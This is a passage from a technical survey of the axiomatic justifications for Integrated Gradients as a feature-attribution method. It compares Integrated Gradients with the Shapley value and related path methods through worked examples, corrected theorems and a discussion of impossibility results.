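The proof begins with features that all go from 0 to 1, so symmetry preservation applies to every pair. The 2017 argument then shows that all the features move together. For features $i$ and $j$, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a corrected version of its test function,

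$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_ix_j - g_a^2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_ix_j - g_b^2) + g_a^2 ,$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the values at which the two features are level before and after a stretch on which one runs ahead.

Changing units then reduces any other baseline and input to this case. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input stays constant along the path, because the path is monotone. Changing units keeps straight lines straight, so the path is also straight in the original units.

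This argument covers only methods that use one path. The Shapley value, which is an average over paths, also satisfies symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance, so the uniqueness depends on excluding such averages. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the restriction by noting that a single path takes the least computation to evaluate.

### Proportionality

The second characterization corrects the result that Sundararajan and Najmi had tried to derive from Friedman and Moulin's 1999 theorem. Proportionality applies to models that depend only on the sum of the features, with a zero baseline. For example, if a fund's payout depends only on the total invested, each investor's share of the payout should match their share of the investment.

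The Shapley value violates this axiom. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, the output is 27, and proportionality requires attributions of $(9, 18)$. The first feature adds 1 if it joins first and 19 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 10, and the second feature's is 17.

An axiom about sums may seem too narrow to determine the attributions for every model, but affine scale invariance extends its reach. Take $x_1x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, with zero baseline, and write

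$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

The first square has the value 9, which proportionality divides into $(6, 3)$. The second has the value 1. Reversing the sign of feature 2 counts as a change of units and turns this square into a function of a sum, with input $(2, -1)$, so proportionality gives the attributions $(2, -1)$. By linearity, the attributions for $x_1x_2$ are a quarter of the difference between those for the two squares, or $(1, 1)$. Every polynomial is a combination of such powers of weighted sums, so the same reasoning determines its attributions.

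Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the 1999 theorem directly instead of repeating this calculation. Non-decreasing positivity ensures that the method gives non-negative shares for non-decreasing models with zero baseline, so the theorem applies to these models and yields Integrated Gradients. The paper extends the result to other models by adding and subtracting a linear term, to other baselines by changing units, and to ReLU networks by using the squeezing argument. Unlike the 2020 version, its list of axioms includes completeness and omits dummy and symmetry, which follow from the rest.

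Economists have long used this approach. *Cost sharing*, an article on cost functions with kinks, credits two papers from 1982 with proving that only Aumann-Shapley prices satisfy a set of five axioms when costs are differentiable. One of the axioms links the prices of several goods to the price of a single good.

### Symmetric monotonicity

The third characterization adapts an idea from Young's *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (1985). Young considered a firm that divides common costs among its products, where product managers may try to alter production to their own advantage. To reward efficiency, the firm should charge a product less per unit if that product's marginal cost falls everywhere.

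For attributions, the analogue of marginal cost is a feature's slope, and the analogue of unit cost is its attribution divided by the distance it travels. Symmetric monotonicity requires that

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \le \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_j}\ \text{ throughout the box} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{A_i(F)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{A_j(G)}{x_j - x'_j} ,$$

for any two models $F$ and $G$ and any two features that change. A feature that does not change gets zero. The comparison between different features is essential. If the axiom compared a feature only with itself across two models, every average of monotone path methods would satisfy it.

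The axiom requires equal slopes to give equal attributions per unit change in the feature. Together with dummy and completeness, this determines the attributions for the model $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Its slope in feature 1 is $x_2^2$, which is also the slope of the model $x_2^3/3$ in feature 2. The second model depends only on feature 2, so dummy and completeness give that feature the whole output, $1/3$. Feature 1 must therefore receive $1/3$ for $x_1x_2^2$, and completeness leaves $2/3$ for feature 2. Integrated Gradients gives these same attributions. The Shapley value assigns $1/2$ to feature 1, which violates the axiom.

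The general proof works the same way. It moves one power at a time from one feature to another until the result is a product whose attributions are already known, and this covers all polynomials. For any other real-analytic model, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn choose polynomials whose slopes in a given feature are just above and just below the model's. By monotonicity, the model's attribution for that feature must then lie between the polynomials' attributions.

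For real-analytic models, the other axioms imply non-decreasing positivity. ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere, so a uniqueness proof for them must either assume non-decreasing positivity or use a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares the effects of small finite changes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove uniqueness both ways.

### A rule for monomials

The last characterization starts from monomials, which are products of powers such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. With zero baseline and input $(2,2)$, this model's output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both have joined. On the straight path, the slope in feature 1 is $100 \cdot (2t)^{100}$, so Integrated Gradients gives that feature

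$$2\int_0^1 100\,(2t)^{100}\,dt = \frac{100}{101}\cdot 2^{101} ,$$

and feature 2 gets the remaining $1/101$. The product has 101 factors, and each feature gets credit in proportion to how many of them it supplies. In general, if $m_i$ is the power of feature $i$, measured from its baseline value, its share is $m_i/(m_1 + \dots + m_n)$.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) showed that this monomial rule determines the attributions for more general models. Linearity extends the rule from monomials to every polynomial, including the Taylor polynomials of a model around the baseline. The paper's continuity condition requires the attributions for these Taylor polynomials to converge to the model's attributions as more terms are added. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only method that can satisfy linearity, continuity and the monomial rule.

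The 2025 paper omits linearity from the statement of the theorem, although its summary table includes it. Linearity is necessary because a method that matches Integrated Gradients on monomials but doubles the Integrated Gradients attributions for all other models satisfies both the monomial rule and the continuity condition.

The continuity condition is also too strong for real-analytic models in general. One counterexample is the one-feature sigmoid model $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ with baseline 0 and input 4. Its Taylor series around 0 converges only for inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so the Taylor polynomials' values at 4, and their attributions, swing ever more widely. Integrated Gradients itself therefore violates the condition. The theorem holds if it is restricted to models whose Taylor series converges on a region around the whole box. It also holds for every continuously differentiable model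 if the condition replaces Taylor polynomials with any polynomials whose values and slopes converge uniformly to the model's on the box.

With either correction, the choice of method depends entirely on the monomial rule. If one replaces that rule with an equal split among the features in each monomial, the same proof shows that the Shapley value is the unique method.

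## Up to 2026: how far the corrected theorems justify choosing Integrated Gradients

The corrected theorems prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties. This is a reason to use it only if the user wants those properties, and several of them have plausible alternatives.

### The axioms that single out the straight path

Affine scale invariance covers only changes of unit and zero point, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It looks hard to reject, since nobody wants an explanation to depend on that choice. But people also recode features in other ways, such as taking the logarithm of an income, and recodings that aren't affine can change the attributions. For example, the volume of a box with a square base is its height times the square of its side, which is the model $x_1x_2^2$ again. With a zero baseline and a height and side of 1, Integrated Gradients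 gives the height $1/3$ and the side $2/3$. If the model receives the area of the base instead of the side, the volume is a plain product, and the height gets $1/2$.

The Shapley value assigns $1/2$ to the height either way, because it uses only the outputs at combinations of baseline and input values, and these outputs stay the same however one records the base. A user who wants attributions that stay the same under every recoding therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

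The monomial rule has the same weakness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it equitable to give feature 1 $100/101$ of the credit for $x_1^{100}x_2$, and they call an equal split naive. But if the model receives $x_1^{100}$ as its first feature, the same rule splits the credit equally.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. There is a better case for it than they make, because a single neuron applies a function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Together with affine scale invariance, proportionality requires crediting each input in proportion to what it adds to that sum. For example, the output of the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2 - 3)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(1/4, 3/4)$, in line with the weights. The Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because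 neither input can activate the neuron alone. The Integrated Gradients answer seems natural to someone thinking about weights, while someone thinking about what would happen without each input would probably find the Shapley value more natural.

Symmetric monotonicity is harder to judge because its main consequence is hard to see. It gives feature 1 of $x_1x_2^2$ the same credit per unit as feature 2 of $x_2^3/3$ because both have slope $x_2^2$, even though this slope grows with the other feature in the first model and with the feature's own value in the second. It therefore treats an interaction between two features like the curvature of a single feature, which a supporter of the Shapley value would dispute.

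Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method, and they point out that Friedman and Moulin showed in 1999 that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property. In their view, the distinctive axioms indicate the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable, and other contexts may require axioms that exclude it.

### Hidden neurons and paths that turn back

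Non-decreasing positivity, the condition that repaired the first step of the 2017 argument, is reasonable for a network's inputs but less convincing for its hidden neurons. In 2018 Kedar Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed conductance, a measure of a hidden neuron's importance. It is calculated by moving the input along the straight path, as in Integrated Gradients, and recording how much of the change in output passes through each neuron.

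Let $H$ be the part of the network that computes a hidden layer from the input, and $G$ the part that computes the output from that layer. If $\gamma$ is the straight path between baseline and input, the conductance of neuron $j$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d H_j(\gamma(t))}{dt}\, dt .$$

This is a path method for $G$ along $H(\gamma(t))$, the path the hidden layer follows as the input changes. The hidden path can curve and turn back even though the input path is straight.

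Suppose a network has one input $x$, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden neurons with values $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 4x(1-x)$. The output is $h_1h_2$. The second neuron rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the hidden layer starts at $(0,0)$ and ends at $(1,0)$. The neurons' conductances are $2/3$ and $-2/3$, respectively. The negative conductance violates non-decreasing positivity for the same reason as the detour around the unit square, which had the same product and end points.

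Applying Integrated Gradients directly to the hidden layer gives $(0,0)$ and satisfies the axiom. However, the straight path passes through states such as $(1/2, 0)$, which this network cannot produce for any input. Conductance uses only states that the network reaches. Lundstrom and colleagues, who introduced non-decreasing positivity, conclude from conductance that non-monotone paths are useful.

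They also tested conductance on ResNet-152, an image classifier, by switching off neurons in order of their average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than removing neurons at random. In a dense layer near the output, the order made little difference. These results support using conductance to rank some neurons, but the tests didn't compare it with a method that satisfies the axiom.

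### Letting the model choose the path

Linearity can also be a disadvantage. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) argued that a straight path collects noise wherever it crosses regions with steep, irrelevant slopes. Their method chooses its path as it goes, at each step moving only the features with the smallest absolute slopes among those that have not yet reached their input values. In practice it moves about a tenth of the remaining features at a time.

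Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry preservation. It also satisfies non-decreasing positivity because its path is monotone. Kapishnikov and colleagues say this does not contradict the uniqueness of Integrated Gradients, because other paths may preserve symmetry for one given function. They leave additivity for further study, but a small example shows that the method is not additive.

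Let the baseline be $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. For $x_1x_2$, the two slopes are equal along the diagonal, so both features move together and each gets $1/2$. If we add a small term $cx_1$, with $c > 0$, the slope at the baseline is $c$ in feature 1 and zero in feature 2, so feature 2 moves all the way first and gets nothing. Feature 1 then gets $1 + c$, whereas linearity would require $(1/2 + c,\ 1/2)$.

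Even a tiny $c$ reduces feature 2's credit to zero. Two nearly identical models can get very different explanations, which should worry even a user who has no interest in adding models together. Kapishnikov and colleagues also offer a version that returns the path to the straight line at regular points, called anchors. With 20 anchors, feature 2 gets $10/21$, or about 0.48, for any positive $c$.

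Lundstrom and colleagues proved a lemma that explains why linearity excludes such methods. If two models have the same slope in a feature everywhere, their difference does not depend on that feature. Dummy then requires the feature's attribution for the difference to be zero, so by linearity its attributions in the two models must be equal. A feature's attribution can therefore depend only on the slope in that feature, but Guided Integrated Gradients compares the slopes in all features.

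The guided path brought attributions closer to what people marked in photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the pixels of the annotated object above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, Integrated Gradients scored 0.655 and the guided method 0.712. An edge detector, which ignores the network, scored 0.610. On retina scans, Integrated Gradients scored 0.833 and the guided method only 0.619, but the guided method reached 0.863 with 20 anchors. Agreement with human annotations doesn't establish what a network relies on, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017.

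### Two replacements for completeness

Completeness allows large positive and negative attributions to cancel. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, regard this as a flaw and propose an axiom called Strong Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |F(x) - F(x')| .$$

Geodesic Integrated Gradients integrates along a path that avoids steep regions of the model. The abstract of the paper that introduced it claims that it is the only method that satisfies Strong Completeness, but the introduction limits this claim to path-based methods.

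Both claims are false. For the model $x_1 - x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, every path gives the attributions $(1, -1)$. Their absolute values add up to 2, but the change in output is 0, so no path method can satisfy the axiom for all models. A method that doesn't use a path can satisfy it, for instance by dividing the change in output equally among all features. Strong Completeness is also incompatible with the older axioms, because completeness, dummy and linearity together require the attributions $(1, -1)$ in this example. These attributions cancel because one feature really does raise the output and the other lowers it.

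The definition of the path also does not always determine a single attribution. Salek and Enguehard look for the shortest path, where length is the total amount the output changes along the path, counting both rises and falls as positive. For $x_1x_2$, every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ has length 1, so the definition leaves open which of the attributions $(0,1)$, $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(1,0)$ to use. Their two approximations settle the choice by adding a penalty for distance. The reported gains over Integrated Gradients on photographs therefore concern a particular approximation, and Strong Completeness does not explain them.

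Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, change the total itself. They draw baselines at random from the straight line between the original baseline and the input, and average the resulting Integrated Gradients attributions. If every point on the line is equally likely, this is the same as weighting the gradient at position $\alpha$ by $\alpha$:

$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

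The attributions now add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, they are $(1/4, 1/2)$ instead of $(1/3, 2/3)$. Linearity, dummy, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance still hold.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of the attributions falls to a third. But the attributions also shrink. For a linear model they halve, so the typical error rises by about 15 percent relative to the attribution. The weighting also works badly for the saturated scores that motivated Integrated Gradients. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the brightness range and then stays flat, roughly as in the fireboat example. Its average along the path is 0.9, so the new attributions add up to only 0.1, whereas completeness would require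 them to add up to 1.

### Uniqueness inside a network

Some researchers have continued to rely on a uniqueness claim when applying Integrated Gradients inside language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a paper from Apollo Research, uses the method to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next, including in GPT-2. It describes Integrated Gradients as the only method with five properties, including consistency under changes of coordinates. The paper wants this consistency because a hidden layer's activations form a vector that can be described along any set of axes, and the choice of axes should not affect the explanation.

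The argument starts from Friedman's theorem, so it has the same gap as the 2017 proposition and needs non-decreasing positivity as an extra assumption. One version of the fifth property requires only that if an axis points from the baseline to the activation vector, the coordinate along that axis gets all the credit. The Shapley value also satisfies this version if it is recomputed in the new coordinates, because only one coordinate differs between the baseline and the activation vector.

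A stronger version requires the method to follow the same curves in every coordinate system and to satisfy non-decreasing positivity in each. Only Integrated Gradients meets both requirements, and the proof is short. If one axis points from the baseline to the activation vector, every other coordinate has the same value at both ends. A monotone path cannot change those coordinates in between, so it must be straight. The proof also covers averages over paths, and it does not require symmetry preservation or proportionality.

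For hidden layers, this is probably the most natural way to get uniqueness. But it requires monotone paths, and conductance drops that requirement so that its paths contain only states the network can reach. The theorem also doesn't cover the interaction strengths in *The Local Interaction Basis*, because they are root mean squares of attributions over a data set, and squaring destroys both linearity and completeness.

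### Choices that come before the theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi made a broader objection to uniqueness arguments in their paper on the Shapley value. Researchers had justified Shapley explanations by citing the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies certain axioms. But they could turn a model into a game in many ways, depending on how they used the model and its training data, and the resulting games give very different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote that this left the uniqueness result "meaningless".

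The objection applies to Integrated Gradients in a milder form. Its theorems take the baseline as given, but the attributions depend on which baseline is chosen. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the attributions are $(1/2, 1/2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with baseline $(1,0)$. Both results are correct, since each explains the change in output from a different starting point.

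In practice, it can be hard to know which baseline to choose. Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran Integrated Gradients with different baselines. On ImageNet photographs, its score rose from 0.655 with a black baseline to 0.689 when they averaged over two random baselines. On retina scans, the same change lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.791.

A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the photograph shows a blackbird or, in one of Salek and Enguehard's examples, dark jets. Every other monotone path also gives these pixels zero, so the same is true of every method that the four axioms of the repaired first step allow.

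### What an attribution can tell its user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions can answer practical questions about a model, such as whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some feature to improve the chance of approval, or whether altering a watermark on an X-ray changes the diagnosis. Both questions concern the model's behaviour near the actual input.

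Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and "linear". Linear here means only that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and every average of monotone path methods satisfy both conditions.

An example with a single feature, baseline 0 and input 1, illustrates this. Let one model be $F(x) = x$. Let another rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then fall through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, yet a slight increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Conversely, changing a model near the baseline can give the feature any attribution without altering the model's behaviour near the input.

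Suppose a user guesses from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the user's worst success rate over all models whose output rises and the worst over all models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is rich enough to contain the counterexamples, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

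A worst case over all possible models may have little bearing on the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, and tested attributions on 20 inputs per network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley explanations, were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images.

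These results do not favour the Shapley value or a curved path over Integrated Gradients, because the theorem applies to all of them equally. They also follow from the purpose of Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to credit features even where the output has levelled off. It is therefore a mistake to read its attributions as predictions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example from clinical trial research, where researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

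For questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on those inputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5 percent moves the output by more than 1 percent. If the model's slopes are no greater than 1, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of such cases without false alarms. This takes far more computation than Integrated Gradients, but it tests the user's question directly and doesn't require choosing a baseline or path.
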